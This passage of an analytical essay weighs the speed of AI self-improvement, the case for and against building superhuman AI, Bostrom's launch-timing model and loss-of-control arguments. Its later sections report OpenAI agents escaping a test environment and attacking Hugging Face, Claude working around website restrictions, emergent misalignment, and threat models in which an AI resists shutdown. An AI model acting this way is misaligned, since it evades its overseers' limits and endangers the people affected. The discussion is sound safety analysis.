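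If only people do the research and their number stays fixed, percentage growth slows down. Once AI does it, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1+γ−β), with three possible results:

- If β is greater than γ, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows. Progress continues, but its percentage rate falls and the acceleration fades.
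- If they are equal, growth is exponential.
- If γ is greater than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the last case self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that fully automating research is not enough to produce it, and that Good was wrong to assume it was. They also roughly estimated how close AI was to the threshold in September 2026. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably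 overestimated their gains.

On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to become a runaway process. AI progress could still double in speed without one. In the model, a loop at 50% of the threshold would eventually double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, if the other inputs kept growing as before. Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop has been getting stronger.

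The biggest unknown is whether AI labour can substitute for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two models. In one, labour substitutes easily for computing power, so the loop of AI improving AI could accelerate without more chips. In the other, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, extra labour is almost useless without more computing power. Much depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large ones.

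The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model from 1985 in which AI takes over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody expects this literally, because training a model or building a chip factory will always take some minimum time. According to the paper, growth would plausibly speed up until it reached the limit set by these minimum times, continue at a fast exponential rate, and then level off as AI approached some ceiling. That ceiling might come from the training data or from neural networks themselves, and could be far below the greatest intelligence physically possible.

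Even a simple tenfold speed-up, with no explosion at all, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from the assessment of Anthropic that METR released on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in, and they stress that most such information had come from AI companies themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the project. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI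 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

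The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

Unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that AI progress jumped once in spring 2026 and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that anyone looking only at public models could reach that view.

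METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the reasons for the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain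 how to put it together.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

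### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two units and compute one, the total would have to double from three to six, and algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's figure is uncertain and AI caused only part of the acceleration.

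Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. By the formula for research output, if experimental compute grows as before, the necessary increase in labour is:

increase in labour = (increase in the rate of new ideas)^(1/a)

Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. Then 1/a is 2, and squaring 2 to 3 gives 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. The answer changes a lot with a:

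| How much labour matters (a) | Labour needed if ideas arrive twice as fast | Labour needed if ideas arrive three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ (labour matters more) | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| ½ (equal) | 4 times | 9 times |
| ⅓ (computing power matters more) | 8 times | 27 times |
| ¼ (computing power matters much more) | 16 times | 81 times |

If computing power matters more, AI can explain METR's result only if it is already helping researchers enormously. Further help would then bring less, since doubling labour again raises research output by only 19% when a is ¼, compared with 41% when a is ½. If extra labour is useless without more experiments, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, no increase in labour could explain the result. Then either the acceleration has another cause, or AI helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

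Cotra then accounts for ideas becoming harder to find during the months of faster progress, and settles on an increase to perhaps ten times today's level. She says this is more like letting researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside than like giving each of them a team of ten, since they would not lose time coordinating.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence, because other plausible values of *a* would have given very different answers. People also judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

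Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than research gets harder. METR's figures show that this happened for about a year at one company, which is too short to establish that it will continue.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

On 10 November, five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

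They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would meet the strictest definitions of AGI, and it would be superintelligent if it outperformed those experts by a wide margin.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
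| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The results are less independent than they look, because several methods use data from the same company and some use its staff's self-reports. The project's full model also failed an important test. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They do not yet know why the model was wrong, and when they also require it to match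 a smaller speed-up in May, its forecasts move later. Changing their forecasts was therefore a sensible response to surprising evidence, but the precise dates deserve little confidence.

### Doubts about speed

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he thinks this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, developers need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace, so better AI may go towards maintaining that pace instead of increasing it. He also saw no sign of acceleration.

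METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against that last observation. It weakens his main argument less, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace for a while. Naam takes his model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures suggest that the loop would have to become stronger, but by less than a factor of two, to sustain itself. Their estimate used reports from engineers, though, and Naam doubts that impressive figures from AI companies carry over to real research.

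More recent reports don't settle the matter either. Suppose that AI's effect on productivity at Anthropic rose from fourfold in April to twelvefold in early November. If the company's models improved at twice the usual pace, they would have gained roughly 15 points on the index. A tripling over 15 points works out to growth of about 8% per point, still below the 15% threshold. By this very rough calculation, even enthusiastic reports from inside the company don't show self-sustaining acceleration. But they don't rule out its starting soon, because the calculation averages over seven months and the effect may be growing.

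The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog and took no side in his introduction. He doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he expects AI in 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. He seems right about where AI may end up, but the date matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in capabilities would leave less time to develop safeguards, and that laws and institutions might fall behind.

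In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever people do, but doubts that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world almost at once. One general reason Williams gives is that changes this large and fast hardly ever happen, so anyone who predicts one needs very strong evidence.

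Williams admits he knows of no decisive argument for his side. The sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. He thinks the enthusiasts are right about the direction, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. His general reason for doubt also weakens as evidence comes in. It was a good reason to doubt that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has now proved.

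### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about the scale of AI's advance as well as its speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a very capable AI system need not be very powerful. Power also requires money, access and permission to act, which people can withhold.

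They add that in some fields, skilled people already perform close to the best possible level. In chess, more calculation improves play almost without limit, but elections depend on so many accidents that even a perfect reasoner would often predict them wrongly. They therefore expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

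Economists find a similar gap between AI capabilities and economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation, which would still be very high for a rich country. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could rapidly get better at tasks that computers can check, including improving algorithms, without getting much better at the wider range of work the economy needs. This is Chalmers's worry that skill at designing AI might not bring other abilities with it.

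Capability is distinct from power, so a superintelligence would not automatically control the world. But companies have strong reasons to give capable systems money and access, because systems that must wait for approval are slower and less useful. According to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of coding agents a day by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Some capabilities also bring power without anyone's permission. A system that is very good at finding security flaws can gain access that its owners never gave it, as the attacks on Hugging Face showed.

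## Reasons to create superhuman AI

People who want superhuman AI mostly want it because it could cure their diseases, make them richer and protect them from catastrophes. A few also think that minds greater than ours would be worth creating for their own sake, even if they eventually replaced us.

### Medicine and science

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, is a detailed early account of the benefits. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay covers the five to ten years after such a system arrives.

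Amodei doesn't expect superhuman AI to solve every problem at once, because more intelligence helps little where something else limits progress. For example, biology experiments have to wait for cells to divide, particle physicists lack data, and laws and habits change slowly.

Amodei is most hopeful about biology. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that comes from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial version since the 1980s but took 25 years to see how to use it. The same few people also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that a shortage of talent limits the field. He guesses that AI systems designing and directing experiments could make these discoveries ten times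 as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Clinical trials would slow this down, but he thinks they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

In hindsight, CRISPR could have been developed sooner, but we can't infer from this how many similar tools a clever enough researcher could still discover. The experiments that follow a good idea may also take years, as Mukunda says of cancer research.

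Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's disease. He thinks it could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The cancer figure is higher than his own argument supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, so compressing a century of progress would not achieve a 95% cut.

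The lifespan forecast also depends on more than a continuation of past progress. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, whereas going from 75 to 150 requires slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference and points out that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years.

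### Abundance and protection

Superhuman AI could reduce scarcity by making skilled work cheap. If AI designed a power station, the design might eventually cost little more than the chips and electricity used to produce it. Somebody would still have to build the power station, and land, energy and raw materials would still be limited.

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries' economies grow 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. A decade of such growth would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a year to about $12,400. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, but 20% is far above anything Moll and Imas consider likely for the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei is less confident about economics than about medicine, because corruption and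 weak institutions can prevent good advice from working. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

Superhuman AI might protect people from other dangers. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help develop defences against engineered diseases, warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions and help countries avoid war. The case is clearest for natural pandemics, because there is no opponent who may also have AI, as there is in a war. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, and he worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance.

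Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to get powerful AI first and share its benefits with countries that join them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) likewise argues that well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much while others with worse aims press ahead. This gives a country or company a reason to build superhuman AI if others are going to build it anyway, but not a reason to want anyone to build it. Each competitor can also make the same argument about the others. Amodei calls the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks.

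### Which expectations have evidence

Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and parts of his description now fit existing systems. He expected it to prove unsolved theorems, and AI systems have since settled three of the most famous problems in mathematics. He expected it to work alone for days or weeks, and the best models now complete about half of the well-specified tasks that take a person a working week. But he expected it to outperform the most capable people at everything done on a computer, and the best agents still fail at most freelance projects.

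His forecasts for medicine and growth cover the years after powerful AI arrives. Even if that period began now, nobody could judge whether they were right until 2031 to 2036. The mathematical results support them only weakly, because proving a theorem doesn't require cell cultures or patients, as medical research does.

### Bostrom's break-even

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how much risk would be worth taking for benefits as large as Amodei hopes for. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so people are not safe without superintelligence either. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

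His calculation takes the person-affecting view and counts only people who are already alive. Suppose that they expect to live L₀ more years on average without superintelligence and L₁ more years with it. Launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once. It raises the number of years they can expect if:

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

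The answer depends heavily on L₁. Bostrom also tries an L₁ of 60 years, in case ageing remains unsolved. Amodei's lifespan of 150 years would give the median person about 120 more years. Making life twice as good has the same effect in the formula as doubling L₁.

| Years people can expect after a successful launch | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
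| 120 | 67% | 83% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Some readers thought Bostrom was calling a 97% risk of extinction acceptable. He replied in the comments on the paper's online version that the figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that the simple model leaves out many things that matter.

The break-even risk also differs between people. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 60 years left would gain on average at any risk below 25%, and someone with eight years left at any risk below 71%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the healthy and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

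### The best date

People can also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The years that people can expect if the launch happens at time t are:

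E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the years they live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to:

p(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. Another year of work would then remove roughly two more percentage points of risk, but the deaths that would occur during that year at the present rate would be about as great a loss. If the risk is already below 19%, it is best to create superhuman AI now. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress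 makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile.

People may also care less about years further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years then count as about 33 and the present 40 as about 18, so the break-even risk for choosing between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If successful AI adds only 20 years, the break-even risk falls from 33% to 15%.

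Finally, the thousandth extra year may be worth less to someone than the tenth. Bostrom represents this by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, an exponent he bases on studies of how people value length of life. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would be worth only about 14 times as much.

Each row of the table adds one of these changes to the row above. A tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year throughout.

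| What the calculation includes | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years only | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These delays are fairly stable, but much less so when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and only 1% of it disappears each year, the best delays for the four rows are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years. Even the best launch date can be very dangerous. In the last row of the table, a launch after 8.4 years still carries a 21% chance of killing everyone.

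In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his example, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for the following year, nearly halving it overall. If AGI were available now, the best pause would be 1.3 years, whether the risk started at 20% or 50%. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely.

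That advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but has not measured. It also requires that developers can stop at the right moment and that the system behaves the same way in tests as it will later. He says his analysis does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom says he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk, and that the number matters less in his fuller models. With a 3% discount rate, even a billion years would raise the break-even only from 44% to about 45%. But a smaller number would make a big difference, as the 15% figure shows, and Amodei warns that medicine may not be able to extend life indefinitely.

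The average also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires received it and lived another 1,400 years, average life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be close to zero. The calculation also excludes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

Other routes to the same benefits, such as narrower AI systems for medical research, would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom calculates that if death rates fell before the launch to the level he expects after it, the 1.3-year pause for a starting risk of 50% would become 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a lower discount rate. One reader objected that he never estimates how likely such a fall is, although he gives detailed schedules for safety progress. Bostrom answered that research on ageing has been slow so far,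 and that if AI short of superintelligence speeds it up, that is another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

The comparison with surgery has an important flaw, because a patient can refuse an operation, and if it fails, only the patient dies. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that a patient needs to know the odds before deciding, and that working them out does not settle who should decide. That is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but it does not justify launching a superhuman AI because of the result.

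### Future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out everyone who has not been born yet, and this is the most important omission. If people die out, they lose their own remaining years, and nobody comes after them. Bostrom told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible position, so it is worth knowing what it implies.

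Even modest concern for later generations lengthens the best delay. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. By the formula above, the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, and people still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

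The same reader found a disturbing consequence of Bostrom's footnote that the risk can also stand for the fraction of people who die. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with long lives for the other 3%. Nearly everybody would find the second outcome monstrous, but anyone who cares about the future should prefer it because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that the lottery's results would be very unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't make extinction any better.

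In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. He observed that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a great deal. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who count all possible lives equally, should care about safety and not speed. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady size, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of those lives, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.000001 percentage points.

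Other dangers still limit how long it makes sense to wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the yearly risk that something else destroys civilisation first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would no longer raise the chance of success by more than that yearly risk. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a successful launch would remove them. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is 29 years away, when the risk is below 1%. Bostrom's model gives eight months from the same starting point because it also counts ordinary deaths, and a person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times the yearly chance of extinction in this example.

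Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity if the other dangers are larger or safety work is slower. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, since it could tempt such people to launch superhuman AI sooner.

Bostrom's two papers use different values, a conflict he had noticed long before 2026. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, records that the person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people now alive. If every possible future life counts, however, almost nothing that happens to living people can outweigh those future lives. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom values reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more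 than a hundred million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally, and he now says the same about *Optimal Timing*.

Most people probably hold a view between the two. They care more about their parents and children than about strangers in a million years, but they would still care if humanity ended. The reader's 10% sacrifice is a rough version of that view, and it delayed the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

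### Machines as successors

Some people think superhuman AI would be valuable even if it did nothing for us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit our culture and eventually leave us behind. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

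1. What makes humanity valuable is its minds, with their knowledge, creativity and experiences, and not its biology.
2. Machines could have minds of this kind that are greater than ours.
3. So a future that belongs to such machines could be at least as good as one that belongs to people.

The first premise has some appeal. If a person could replace each failing brain cell with an artificial one and go on thinking and feeling as before, it would be odd to say their life had lost its value.

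The second premise combines several traits that may not occur together. A superintelligence might achieve its goals superbly but have no experiences. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. A superintelligence's goals might also be worthless or cruel. Van Belle considers the idea that beings with greater sentience would also be more moral, but has little confidence in it, since power can corrupt and AI could become very powerful without becoming more conscious.

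Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't show that replacing people is acceptable. Parents may be glad to have children who surpass them, but that doesn't entitle the children to take the house their parents live in. We could also create valuable machine minds without giving up our own future, if they left room for us. And even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it could still be bad.

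The two ways of counting people also lead to different conclusions about the happiness of machines. On the person-affecting view, machines that do not yet exist lose nothing if nobody creates them, so their happiness is no reason to build them. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives has to count their happiness, and might even prefer them to people if they could live better lives with fewer resources. The reasoning that led Bostrom to put safety first in 2003 could therefore lead someone else to welcome machines replacing us. *Optimal Timing* leaves out the moral status of digital minds, along with other "arcane" questions.

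### Whether AI systems matter morally

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it by harming it. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. There is no agreed test for sentience in machines. Van Belle classifies language models as potentially sentient, but notes that this is a minority view among AI researchers.

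Asking the system whether it has feelings is not much help. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Claude gave a wrong account of how it added two numbers, which is a reason to doubt what models report about their own workings. A denial would also be weak evidence, since developers can train a model to give one.

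Van Belle favours precaution, which means protecting a being that might be sentient without waiting for proof. The United Kingdom did this for octopuses and lobsters in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022. Precaution has greater downsides with machines. If people protected a machine that felt nothing, they might give up medical discoveries or hesitate to switch off a dangerous system, without benefiting anyone. If they ignored one that could suffer, developers might run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

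Whether superhuman AI would have moral status affects the other reasons for building it. Much of the expected abundance comes from machines working around the clock without pay, which could amount to forced labour if the machines had interests of their own. Developers also make models safer by testing them under stress, retraining them and deleting versions that behave badly. Doing any of this to a being with moral status would need a justification, even when people's safety depended on it.

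## Reasons not to create superhuman AI

Many opponents of superhuman AI expect people to lose control of it and die as a result. Others would object even to a system that obeyed its owners perfectly, because it could give a few people enormous power and leave everyone else with little to do or decide. People also disagree about who should be allowed to take such a risk, which a handful of companies are now taking for everybody.

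### The argument from loss of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers do not choose an AI system's goals directly. Training produces them.
2. These goals will probably differ from the ones the developers intended.
3. Whatever its goals, the system can achieve them better with more resources, and usually can't achieve them if people switch it off.
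4. A system far more capable than people would defeat them if they tried to stop it.

A superhuman AI would not have to hate people to kill them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests that it might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include their survival.

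The research leaders of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. If the four steps were independent, each would have to be about 97% likely for the chance of extinction to reach 90% (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.9). At 80% each, it would be 41%. The steps are not really independent, since a system whose goals are very different from ours also has more reason to resist us, so multiplying their probabilities may understate the risk. Even so, an estimate above 90% requires very high confidence in every step.

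### How training produces goals

A machine can have goals in the relevant sense without wanting things the way people do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that solving a long problem is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. An agent that works for days has to keep to an aim, drop approaches that fail and get around obstacles. Companies train agents to do this because it is useful.

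The first step is largely right about present systems, since nobody sets their weights by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says the company's large training runs are experiments that sometimes have surprising results.

Developers choose an AI's training data and the behaviour they reward, so they may be able to shape its character without understanding how it works, just as people bred gentle dogs without understanding the canine brain. However, breeders could watch each generation and breed only from the animals they liked, and a dog that turned out badly could not take control from them, whereas a superhuman AI might take control from its developers.

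For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and it gave us a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. We then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let us satisfy our desires without serving the purpose they evolved for. One weakness of the comparison is that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again.

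Experiments give a better reason for concern. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them to the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. Narrow training had changed the model's general behaviour in a way that nobody intended. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a class. The finding also offers some hope, because good behaviour may spread from one area to others in the same way.

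Pachocki calls generalisation to new situations the fundamental challenge of alignment. He describes two main methods of alignment training. In the first, developers reward actions that follow written principles, which works well on average but can fail where training had gaps. In the second, they try to bring out a good character that the model has already learned from human writing. Later training on very hard tasks can undo the effect of this second method, because the model may learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever gets the task done.

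Several incidents in 2026 fit this description. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a testing environment. Pachocki says the agents still observed one limit, not tricking people into helping them, but violated the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

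Current training therefore does not reliably keep agents within limits. This is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have goals incompatible with human survival, because these agents were mostly trying too hard to finish tasks people had set. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he warns that alignment may not keep up with capability.

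### Resources and the off switch

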